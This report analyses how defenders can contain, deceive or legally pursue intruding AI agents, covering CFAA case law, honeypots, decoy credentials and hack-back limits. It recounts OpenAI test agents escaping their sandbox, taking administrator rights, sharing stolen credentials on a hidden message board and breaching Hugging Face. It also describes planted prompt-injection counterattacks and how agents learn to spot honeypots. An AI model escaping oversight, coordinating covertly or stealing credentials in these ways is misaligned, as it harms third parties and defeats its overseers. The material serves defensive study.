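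Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a company that used Facebook through passwords its users had willingly shared. As Jones Day (2026) summarises the decision, a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have allowed it, and continued access after a cease-and-desist letter violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. A district court agreed with Amazon in March 2026 and issued the injunction, but the appeals court suspended it eight days later.

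On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the CFAA. The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Comet runs on the customer's own computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions but never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and that the agent is a tool. California's anti-hacking law also applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so Amazon's claim under that law was likely to fail too. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the court was also wary of Amazon's theory because it could have exposed ordinary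 customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

Notice therefore achieves less than Amazon had hoped, because warning the company that makes an agent does not by itself make that company a hacker if customers run the agent from their own machines. But the ruling is narrow. The judges were assessing Amazon's chances at an early stage, not deciding the whole case, and they wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley points out that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines and no Hugging Face customer had sent them, so this decision would do little to protect their operator. A plaintiff would still have to show that somebody intended the access.

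The decision also did not limit Amazon's technical powers. In a footnote, the court says that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, and its reasoning does not oblige Amazon to serve an agent it has recognised. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The day before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who used Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

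That message both gives notice and enforces it, and it reaches the customers, who are bound by the conditions. The shop can block an agent this way without going to court, but only while it can recognise the agent, and Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself either. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees a dilemma because site owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will also claim it against harmless ones. The sensible response to an unwelcome agent is for the automated defender to refuse it, state the rule and log the time. If the agent's maker then disguises the agent, the log will help in a contract case.

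### A service account at two in the morning

Suppose an online shop has a service account, a login used by a program, for preparing invoices. The program reads the order database for ten minutes every night at one o'clock. One night the account is still active at ten past two. It lists other databases, tries an internal administration page and changes its approach after each error. The invoice program has never done that, and the behaviour looks like an agent's. It may be an intruder with a stolen password, or a new AI assistant that a colleague connected through the old account without telling anyone.

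| Step | What the defender does | Cost to the shop | Undoing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit | Holds the account to its usual number of requests | Invoices may be late | Seconds, with nothing lost |
| Suspension | Disables the account and ends its open sessions | Invoices stop, as does any other program using the account | Minutes; hours if the shop also replaces the password |
| Isolation | Cuts the server off from the network but leaves it running | Every application on the server stops, perhaps including the checkout | Minutes to reconnect, but only after an inspection; half-finished orders may need repair by hand |

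A defender can apply a rate limit on thin evidence because a mistaken one does little harm. The limit slows the copying of a large database and gives the defender time to wake an engineer. It won't stop an agent that needs only one request to read a file of passwords, so if the account can reach such a file, the defender should start by suspending the account. Disabling the login is not always enough, because sessions already open may continue to work.

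Isolation makes sense if the activity continues from the same server under another account, which suggests that the intruder controls the machine and not just one password. By then the colleague's assistant has become a less likely explanation, though the checkout is still a high price to pay for a mistake. (Which of these steps the software may take without asking anyone is a question of approval rules.)

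The costs in the table depend on details that the shop may not know, such as a refund program that someone connected to the invoice account years ago. The shop can discover them by deliberately suspending the account on a quiet afternoon when its engineers are available.

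## How well does containment hold against an agent that adapts?

An AI agent that fails to get into a machine can read the error message, work out what went wrong and try something else, whereas a computer worm tries the same method on the next machine. The agent can keep adapting for as long as its operator pays for the computing time, so closing its first route is not enough to contain it. Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed, but as Fortune describes it, together they steadily opened a way forward.

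The most detailed record of an attempt to contain agents that adapt comes from OpenAI, whose own test agents got past its measures more than once in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's measures held against some of the same agents, but the two companies' situations differed too much for a fair comparison. Controlled tests, in which researchers run the same attack with and without defences, help to interpret what happened.

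### OpenAI's attempts to contain its own agents

OpenAI kept its test machines off the open internet and supplied them with software through an internal package server. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on this server, and that by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both around that time. OpenAI lists no containment measure for May and concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

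On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents kept their access for another week. They lost it only because they used the server so heavily that it broke down late on 4 July.

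OpenAI responded much more firmly after the outage. On 5 July, it took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day it had rebuilt the server, blocked the functions that the agents had abused, limited the requests they could make and withdrawn a credential that many runs had shared. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached a public website. The first of the runs that Wijk and colleagues studied had started about three hours earlier. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

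The test agents still needed software after the rebuild, so OpenAI had given them another package server of the same kind, with other flaws that nobody yet knew about. The same research model was still behind most of the activity. OpenAI had trained it in the weeks when the old message board and the old route to the internet existed, and thinks this training probably made the model more likely to think of a message board. Wiping the server erased the agents' messages but not what the model had learned. The on-call responders had noticed the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand what the messages meant. They treated the incident as a compromised server, and the agents that had compromised it resumed their work.

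Containment failed again on 19 July, against a different internal model in a separate test. The model found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server, including a stolen key that still worked, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials.

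On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym tests altogether and cut off outbound traffic from the research machines. It later removed the package server from that environment. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed that it had shut down every run of the model family involved. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July, so finding everything took nine days even though OpenAI owned the machines and the models.

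### Why Hugging Face's cut-off held

One of Hugging Face's defences failed before the main attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, on 10 July it rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. The agents started looking for ways around the block, and one was the hijacked container at Modal. OpenAI told the investigators that the container had been useful when direct access to Hugging Face was blocked. The block had delayed the agents a little and encouraged them to work from somebody else's machine.

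On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access by revoking credentials, closing the flaw, rebuilding machines and asking Modal to lock the agents out of the container. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents' transcripts support this account. One agent received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another considered creating an access token to replace one that had stopped working, but also decided to wait. A third reported on the message board that its credential was now invalid.

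| | OpenAI, 5–7 July | Hugging Face, 13 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Were the agents still running? | OpenAI launched tens of thousands of new ones from 7 July | Most of those involved had stopped the day before |
| What could they still reach? | A rebuilt package server, which they needed for their tests | Only what any member of the public could reach |
| What happened to credentials? | OpenAI revoked them and withdrew the shared one from new runs | Hugging Face replaced the stolen ones and, as a precaution, many others |
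| What was left over? | The habits the model had picked up in training | Copies of stolen keys on public web pages, which no longer worked |

The first row probably matters most. noze counts 7,677 actions against Hugging Face on 11 July and 1,130 on 13 July, after most of the runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs stopped at once, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, but suspect an outside process killed them. Nobody knows whether Hugging Face's measures would have held against several hundred fresh agents on 14 July.

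But Hugging Face also had an easier task, as most victims do, because it had no need to give the agents any access and could shut them out completely. OpenAI was trying to contain agents while still running them and supplying them with software, so it had to leave a connection open to programs that were looking for one.

### How the agents shared what they found

Isolating one agent does little to contain an attack if the other agents already know what it knows. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first got Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Wijk and colleagues found that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% that day. If Hugging Face had caught the first agent after half an hour and ended only its session, the others would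 still have had the credentials. To shut them out, Hugging Face would have had to replace every credential on the affected machine, including those not yet misused.

Some agents also risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results might help the group. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A human burglar who sets off an alarm risks prison, which limits how many alarms a gang will test. Each of these agents lost very little from a failed attempt, and the others could learn from it.

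The agents also kept trying after they were blocked. OpenAI calculates that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent was more likely to test the limits of its environment and join in the longer OpenAI let it work. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, so another intruder might give up sooner, but a defender shouldn't count on that.

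OpenAI had excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, so Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents behaved without judging how well the safeguards worked. Because they had far too many transcripts to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught mistakes in its analysis and expect that they missed others, so the percentages are best read as estimates.

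### Tests with defences switched on

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges are the best-known tests of hacking agents, but they measure an agent's ability to attack much better than a defender's ability to contain it. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute was building harder tests with active defences. The network in its December test still had no human defenders.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) isolates the effect of defences more directly. It measures persistence, an intruder's ability to keep its access to a system. The researchers gave each agent the same 128 tasks with the systems' built-in security controls off and then on. These were ordinary controls, such as rules about which software a system will accept. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts worked.

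| Agent | Tasks solved, controls off | Tasks solved, controls on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 (40.6%) | 17 (13.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 52 (40.6%) | 14 (10.9%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 (34.4%) | 13 (10.2%) |

The controls prevented roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the successes, and defenders did not need to identify the intruder or touch a machine outside the network. The agents often mistook a refusal for an ordinary technical error, like the agent that thought Hugging Face's service was overloaded. An intruder that does not realise it has met a security control is less likely to look for a way around it. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may make this mistake less often.

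A success rate of 13% is reassuring when one agent has three tries, but much less so when several hundred agents try and share what works.

### AI defenders against AI attackers

Researchers have been setting automated attackers and defenders against each other for years. In the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, programs found and patched flaws on a purpose-built, isolated network. Later work trained agents by trial and error in simulators such as CybORG and CyberBattleSim. This work is now mainly of historical interest. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simulator agents chose from a fixed list of abstract moves, a skill that does not transfer to real networks.

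The paper's own experiments used language-model agents on networks of real software. An attacking agent first worked alone, and then the attack was repeated with a defending agent that could change settings, watch for intruders and respond to them during the attack. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without a defender, and between 0% and 55% with one.

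Tests on an open-source platform compared three arrangements: one defender at a critical point in the network, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all the machines. The best arrangement cut the attacker's score from 100% to zero in hour-long sessions on networks of 6 and 30 machines. In a military intelligence exercise with no time limit, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a simulated company network, however, the defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%.

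A smaller model, designed to run on a company's own hardware, did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on that company network. It spotted the attacker ten times as fast and removed malicious software that Opus had left in place. But it did not replace the stolen credentials, and it locked itself out of the systems it was defending. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as when there was no defender. OpenAI had a similar problem on 19 July, when a stolen key still worked. In both cases, a quicker alert would have achieved little unless somebody also cancelled the credentials.

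The results probably overstate the defenders' performance. Some of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, companies with a commercial interest in such trials. The scores count captured data and compromised machines, so a defender lost no points for interrupting a service that a real company would need. The defenders also started at the same time as the attacker and spent their first minutes closing weaknesses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of containment from that of ordinary prevention. In the military exercise, the smaller model did as well as the larger one, which the paper attributes to protections the network already had.

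An earlier experiment by Balassone and colleagues, cited in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used contests in which AI agents both attacked and defended. It found no statistically significant difference between the two roles. This result does not support the common assumption that the attacker must win, though it does not prove that the roles are evenly matched either.

### Does failed containment justify going further?

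OpenAI revoked credentials and rebuilt a server, but the agents were on the internet again within two days. A victim might conclude from this that it has to strike back at the machines the agents run on. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports that conclusion, because activity fell most when the agents' runs ended at OpenAI. An intruder that is still running can keep trying, and it needs to find only one route that the defender has missed.

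Hugging Face could not close the route these agents used, because its business depends on accepting uploads from strangers. It could fix the flaw in how it processes datasets, but a later agent may find another. Many companies are in the same position and could not achieve complete containment without shutting down.

When OpenAI's containment failed, the company still had unused options on its own systems. It could have stopped the run on 27 June. It could have kept the tests switched off after 6 July until it understood how the agents were communicating, and it could have cancelled the key that a model found on 19 July if it had known about the theft. On 20 July it took most of the steps it had earlier left out. AISI, by contrast, stopped its agents within an hour of the alert later that month.

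The evidence therefore favours faster and fuller containment over action on other people's machines. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A victim cannot read an intruder's reasoning, but it can set a similar deadline for isolating a machine.

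Mittelsteadt and colleagues also put detection first. They cite research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chances. Disruption is one of the four layers of defence they propose, but they argue that it depends on first finding and understanding the intruder. They expect adaptive agents to vary their behaviour and keep their activity below the level that triggers an alarm. A right to strike back would be of little use against an agent the defender can't see.

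The case for going beyond containment would be stronger if a defender had promptly cut access, replaced every exposed credential and closed the flaw, and new agents had still got back in and done serious harm. OpenAI's failure in early July comes closest, but there the owner of the network had restarted the agents itself. Even a case that met all these conditions would show only that containment was insufficient, not that the proposed strike would work. Hitting the Modal container, for example, would have left the agents running at OpenAI.

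Neither approach can recover data that an intruder has already copied. Hugging Face could cancel its stolen keys, but it had no such remedy for its source code.

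## May a defender deceive an intruding agent?

An agent decides what to do next based on what it reads, and the defender writes much of the text on its own network. A defender can therefore show an intruding agent false information as well as shut it out. Security teams have done this to human intruders for decades, and US lawyers see little wrong with owners putting false data on their own machines. It is less clear that a defender may use text to change what the agent does next, especially if this affects someone else's computer.

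### Decoys and false credentials

Honeypots, or decoy systems, go back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. The simplest imitate a login prompt, while the most elaborate run a complete operating system in which the intruder can work freely while the defender records everything. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that a simple honeypot for AI agents costs about $2,000 a year to run, and a complete system built in-house $61,000 to $120,000.

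A false credential is a password or key that opens nothing and that no program uses. If anyone tries it, the defender gets an alarm. Grafana Labs, a software company, caught an intruder who tested a batch of stolen cloud keys, one of which was false.

False keys would have been well suited to detecting the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents were collecting and sharing credentials, so one would probably have tried a false key planted among the real ones. Hugging Face's monitoring did flag the intrusion, but the use of a false key is much harder to dismiss as innocent than unusual traffic, so it is a better trigger for software that isolates a machine while the staff are asleep.

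A false key can expose an intruder, but it doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a small language model against a mock records service that leaked a working key. The model stole the records in all 20 runs. When Ghifiardi removed the leak, the model failed in all 20. It also failed every time when a false key replaced the leaked one, and in 19 of those runs it used the false key and the service cut it off. Removing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the theft, and the false key added only a way to identify the attacking client. In an earlier trial, the agent ignored decoys placed beside a genuine leak and reached the records in six requests. Ghifiardi used models small enough to run on one machine, so the exact rates are weak evidence about stronger agents.

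### Wasting an intruder's time

Website owners have a milder trick for crawlers that copy pages without permission. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, offers its customers AI Labyrinth, a set of machine-generated pages that link to more such pages. A crawler that follows the links collects worthless text. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* quotes Simon Wistow, a co-founder of Cloudflare's competitor Fastly, saying that deception is meant to "change the economics of attacking". Copying a site stops being worthwhile if it costs more than the text is worth.

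A maze costs a crawler's owner almost nothing if the crawler takes a few hundred pages from each site and moves on. It costs more if the crawler is an AI agent that reads every page with an expensive model, because the operator pays for each word. A maze does little harm to a visitor caught by mistake, who receives some useless pages and can leave. But delay is a poor defence for a database that an intruder can already reach, unless someone uses the time to cut off access.

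### Finding out who is attacking

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, put on the open internet to count attacking AI agents. The decoy's replies contain instructions that an ordinary attack program would ignore. A visitor that follows them is probably either a language model or a curious person, so the decoy also measures how fast the visitor answers, to tell the two apart. In the researchers' tests, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

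Palisade Research's honeypot recorded 8.1 million attempts and 8 potential AI agents in its first three months. By December 2025, the *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed 16.6 million attempts and 14 potential agents, 3 of which had also passed the speed test. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report over 21 million attempts as of early 2026 and the same number of potential agents.

These counts are weak evidence that AI attacks are rare. The decoy mostly attracts attackers who scan the whole internet for easy targets. It also detects only agents that follow the planted text, so a newer model that ignores such text looks like any other bot.

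A more recent method works whether or not the agent obeys. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that require a visitor to supply information, such as a written reason for a change, before handing over what look like valuable credentials. Models differ in how they write, so the researchers compared each text with samples from known models. Using both this comparison and what the agents declared about themselves, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name could still be identified by their writing.

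A victim who identifies the model knows which provider to contact but not who operates the agent, since a popular model has millions of users. The method might not have helped Hugging Face in July, because nobody outside OpenAI would have had samples of an unreleased model's writing.

### Moving the intruder to a copy

A defender can also let the attack continue somewhere harmless. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a web application's code in advance and plan fake pages and secrets to suit it. A program then watched each visitor. If one touched a decoy or attacked a spot the model had marked as risky, the program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

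The researchers tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an attack framework released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using by late August. Opus broke into the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without a defence and in 5 with the decoys. ARTEX broke in on 20 of 40 tasks without a defence and on none with the decoys, although nine of its 40 runs against the decoys were invalid. On 20 new tasks, the decoys reduced ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to none. The program usually identified ARTEX within six requests and half a minute.

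ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the copy, which it broke into 12 times out of 20 on the new tasks. This may be an advantage over blocking. Hugging Face's block on 10 July made the agents look for another route, whereas an agent whose attack seems to be working has little reason to. But Roh and colleagues did not test simply refusing the same visitors, so nobody knows how much the copy adds beyond detection. In the experiment, the program could also always identify which requests came from the attacker. On the internet, an agent that changed its address would be treated as a new visitor.

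The operator may also receive false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, while Opus never did so in 80 runs.

### Planted instructions

A language model receives its operator's orders as text, like everything else it reads while working, so it can mistake something in a file for an order. Security researchers call deliberately exploiting this weakness prompt injection, and they usually worry about criminals using it to hijack someone's assistant. A defender who plants an instruction for an intruding agent to read is exploiting the same weakness.

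The best-known system of this kind is Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested on the models of that time in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. Mantis runs decoy services with obvious flaws next to the real ones. It adds instructions to its replies only after a visitor breaks into a decoy, which it treats as proof of hostile intent. The defender can try either to trap the agent in an endless set of fake folders, where it uses up its operator's money, or to make it run a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent is working from.

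The researchers tested Mantis against three attacking agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice machines rated "very easy". Easy machines made the test harder for Mantis, because an attacker that quickly finds the real flaw may never touch the decoy. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the machines in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent and the machine. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its owner's aim in about 95%.

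Pasquini and colleagues write that hacking back raises ethical and legal concerns that limit where defenders can use it, and they tested their own counterattack only on isolated machines. They also expect an experienced attacker to run the agent in a sealed environment, where taking over the machine would gain the defender little.

Those results are two years old, and the models have changed a lot since. Developers train new models to ignore instructions in the text they read because planted instructions endanger the developers' customers. A defence that works only if the attacking model obeys planted instructions therefore depends on a flaw that developers are trying to remove. Pasquini and Ateniese, two of the three researchers behind Mantis, also worked on *Say Shibboleth*, which avoids planted instructions partly because agents have become better at rejecting them. *AgentSnare* (2026)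 likewise finds that decoys and instructions fixed in advance are less effective at steering advanced agents, and instead builds its decoys during the attack.

Some traps for language models work without planted instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) exploits other weaknesses, such as limited memory and a tendency to get stuck in loops. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that its techniques protected all eleven practice machines they were tried on, mostly without planted instructions.

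### Do agents notice the deception?

*Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 professional human attackers. Horizon3.ai, the security company where all three work, reports that the AI models fell for deception more often than the humans did. The humans fell for it about 37% of the time, according to *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026). The study used a questionnaire, though, and a model may behave differently during an attack than when it picks an answer on a form.

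Some agents identify one decoy but are still fooled by another. In five of its reports, ARTEX called one item a decoy and then presented another planted secret as genuine. In one case, it concluded that a leaked administrator password was fake after the login failed, but still treated a key from the same file as real.

A few lines of advice can make an agent much better at recognising honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues sent the same three models against the same honeypots with and without an explanation of how to recognise them. The models identified 19% of the honeypots without the explanation and 97% with it. They mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Models without the explanation saw the same signs in the honeypots' replies but did not interpret them as signs of deception.

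The honeypots in that test were well-known free programs whose telltale signs other researchers had already published. Decoys built for one application are probably harder to recognise. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts, and the decoys still worked. A well-prepared agent is likely to recognise a standard honeypot that a company never updates. The agent may then tamper with the honeypot instead of leaving, because Cordeiro and colleagues found that an attacker could disable one of the honeypots and make another report false information.

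### Where the law draws the line

The legal risk depends mostly on where the deception has its effect and what it does there.

| What the planted material does | Example | Position in US law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinforms or delays the intruder | Decoy server, false key, maze | Widely accepted on the owner's own machines |
| Makes the agent stop or leave | Text telling it to end its task | Less settled |
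| Reports back from outside the network | Stolen file that reveals where someone opened it | Risky |
| Makes the agent damage or open its operator's machine | The counterattack in Mantis | Resembles hack-back, and is probably unlawful without official authority |

Lawyers broadly agree on the first row. An essay from the policy programme Aspen Digital classes honeypots as permissible if they stay within the owner's system. In *Cyber Offense*, practising lawyers Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) also consider them low-risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering or damaging other people's computers without permission, and placing a fake file on one's own system does neither.

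Neither essay discusses text that makes an agent stop. The defender has a good argument for planting it, because the text sits on the defender's own machine, the intruder chose to read it, and the operator loses only an attack it had no right to make. But the Act defines damage to include any impairment of a system's availability, and someone who plants text to halt another person's program intends something close to that. The case against the defender would be stronger if the agent also stopped doing lawful work elsewhere. That could happen if the agents shared messages, as they did in July, and one of them passed on the planted text.

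Lawyers differ more over traps that the intruder takes back to its own computer. Aspen Digital thinks that a file that wipes the thief's computer is probably illegal, but that the victim could argue it never intentionally accessed that computer, since the thief took the file and the victim sent no commands afterwards. Raghavan and colleagues do not offer this argument, and warn that even a tracking file may break the law if it keeps reporting after the theft.

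That defence would not apply well to Mantis's counterattack. The intruder fetches the text itself, but the text is meant to make it open a connection that the defender then uses to control the attacker's machine. *Say Shibboleth* describes methods that run code on the attacker's machine as a possible form of hack-back. Section 104 would not protect the defender either.

Neither essay cites a court ruling on text planted for an AI agent, and the question may be untested. The nearest decision, the Ninth Circuit's in Amazon's case against Perplexity, addressed a different question but treated a shopping agent as its user's tool. If another court took the same view of an intruding agent, using planted text to make it open its operator's machine to the defender would look much like breaking in with the operator's own tools.

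The machine that runs a planted command may not even belong to the intruding agent's operator. A command planted for the July agents might well have run in the Modal customer's container and given Hugging Face control of a stranger's workspace.

The safest text to plant is a true notice, which deceives no one and costs almost nothing. It can state that the system belongs to a real company, that the visitor has no permission to be there, and whom the agent's operator should contact. Such a notice might stop an agent that has misread its task, though it won't stop a criminal's agent. In Anthropic's tests, one model stopped once it realised that its target was real but others did not, so a notice is not a reliable barrier.

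### Objections to deception

Decoys can catch lawful agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent that had been given the correct key came across the false one, chose it instead and lost its access, although Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false alarms from honeypots. A researcher's crawler or a company's own assistant may also explore and open a file that no employee would touch. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping decoys away from places where its authorised agents work and by making the first response mild, such as the 15-minute suspension Ghifiardi's system used.

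A mistake does more harm in the system that Roh and colleagues built, because it never moves a visitor back from the copy. A customer sent there by mistake could place an order that no one would see. In 117 checks the system never moved a harmless crawler, but the crawler only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything. The researchers advise operators to expect some mistakes and to keep a way of releasing people. Planting instructions carries another risk, because the wrong reader may obey them, including the defender's own AI when it reads the logs.

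Entrapment is the most obvious objection, and the weakest. In US law, entrapment is a defence in a criminal trial for someone whom the government induced to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. It limits police and prosecutors, not a private company that sets up a decoy on its own account, though it could apply if the company were acting for the police. Even a police decoy is usually lawful if it merely offers an opportunity to commit a crime. The objection does have a practical side, because the more a defender advertises a decoy, the less a visit proves about what the agent would have done otherwise. Palisade, for example, gave its honeypot sensitive-looking web addresses and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

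Privacy is a more serious concern. Raghavan and colleagues consider it lawful to record what an attacker sends to a honeypot, but warn that logging keystrokes or taking screenshots on the attacker's device may violate wiretapping laws. Honeypot recordings can also contain other people's information, since intruders sometimes store stolen data on machines they have taken over. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that a honeypot could get an agent to reveal its operator's instructions. If the agent is a customer's shopping assistant, those instructions may include the customer's name and address. Defenders can limit the harm by filling decoys only with invented data and deleting recordings of visitors that prove harmless.

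The last objection is that widespread deception will teach intruders to distrust everything they read. With human attackers, this seems to favour the defender. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional attackers in which those who had merely heard that decoys might be present worked more slowly and made less progress. Pasquini and colleagues hoped that Mantis would make attacks slower and more expensive by forcing operators to put people back in charge of their agents. But suspicion may hinder an AI agent much less than a person. The informed models in the *Rouxii* test rarely mistook the real service for a fake.

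An agent's distrust could also be dangerous in attacks that nobody intended, like those by Anthropic's test models. Each fake company or secret an agent encounters gives it more reason to believe that the next real one is fake too, and to ignore a truthful notice to stop.

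## May a private defender probe, enter or damage systems outside its own network?

A defender that wants to find out where an intruding agent comes from, or stop it at the source, has to look beyond its own network. In the United States, a private company may look at whatever is public. It generally may not enter or damage someone else's machine, even while that machine is attacking it. (Government authorisation, including the US programme of August 2026, is a separate matter.)

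### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

Two parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) matter most to a defender. The first makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, and reading one file can be enough. The second makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, which includes deleting a file or making a server too slow to use. Both parts apply to practically every computer on the internet, and Aspen Digital notes that these can include computers outside the US.

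The CFAA doesn't define authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in an official database. The Supreme Court asked only whether he was allowed to access that part of the system. He had a valid login, so he did not violate the CFAA despite his corrupt purpose. By the same reasoning, a defender's good motives probably don't make unauthorised access lawful.

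The Act has no self-defence clause either, though it exempts authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies. Some scholars think courts should extend to computers an old rule that lets the victim of a theft take limited, peaceful steps to recover property. Aspen Digital cites Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin, who discussed the idea in 2016. A company that relied on this theory would risk making its own staff defendants in a test case.

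The Justice Department's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018 version) advises victims not to access, damage or impair a system that seems to be involved in an attack. The department warns that doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and that the system may belong to another victim. In 2022 it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which means testing for flaws so that someone can fix them. That policy does not cover a company that breaks into a server to get its files back.

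Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue, though the loss must usually reach $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of finding out what happened. If Hugging Face had broken into the container at Modal, Modal's customer could have claimed the cost of its investigation.

### From public records to a disabled machine

Aspen Digital's essay rates eight tactics by how likely they are to be lawful for a private company acting alone.

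| Tactic | What it does | Aspen Digital's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dye packets | Encrypt data automatically when an intruder takes it | Permissible |
| Full packet capture | Records all traffic entering and leaving the defender's network | Permissible |
| Honeypots | Attract and expose intruders with decoys | Permissible |
| Social engineering, dark-web research | Observes or talks to attackers, sometimes under a false identity | Likely permissible |
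| Beacons, keyloggers, screen-grabbers | Report on the attacker from outside the defender's network | Likely impermissible |
| Booby traps | Wipe the computer of whoever takes the data | Likely impermissible |
| Denial-of-service attacks | Flood the attacker's network with traffic | Likely impermissible |
| Ransomware and malware | Lock or alter data on the attacker's machine | Likely impermissible |

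These ratings are estimates, and some categories combine tactics that a court might treat differently. For example, a keylogger records everything someone types, whereas a beacon may report only an internet address. Aspen Digital thinks official authorisation or oversight could make some of the last four tactics lawful.

A defender pursuing the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have started with public records that anyone may read without permission, such as the registers that show which company holds an internet address. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA probably does not forbid even the mass copying of web pages that anyone can view without a password. In July, such a lookup could have led to Modal, whose staff were able to deal with the hijacked container.

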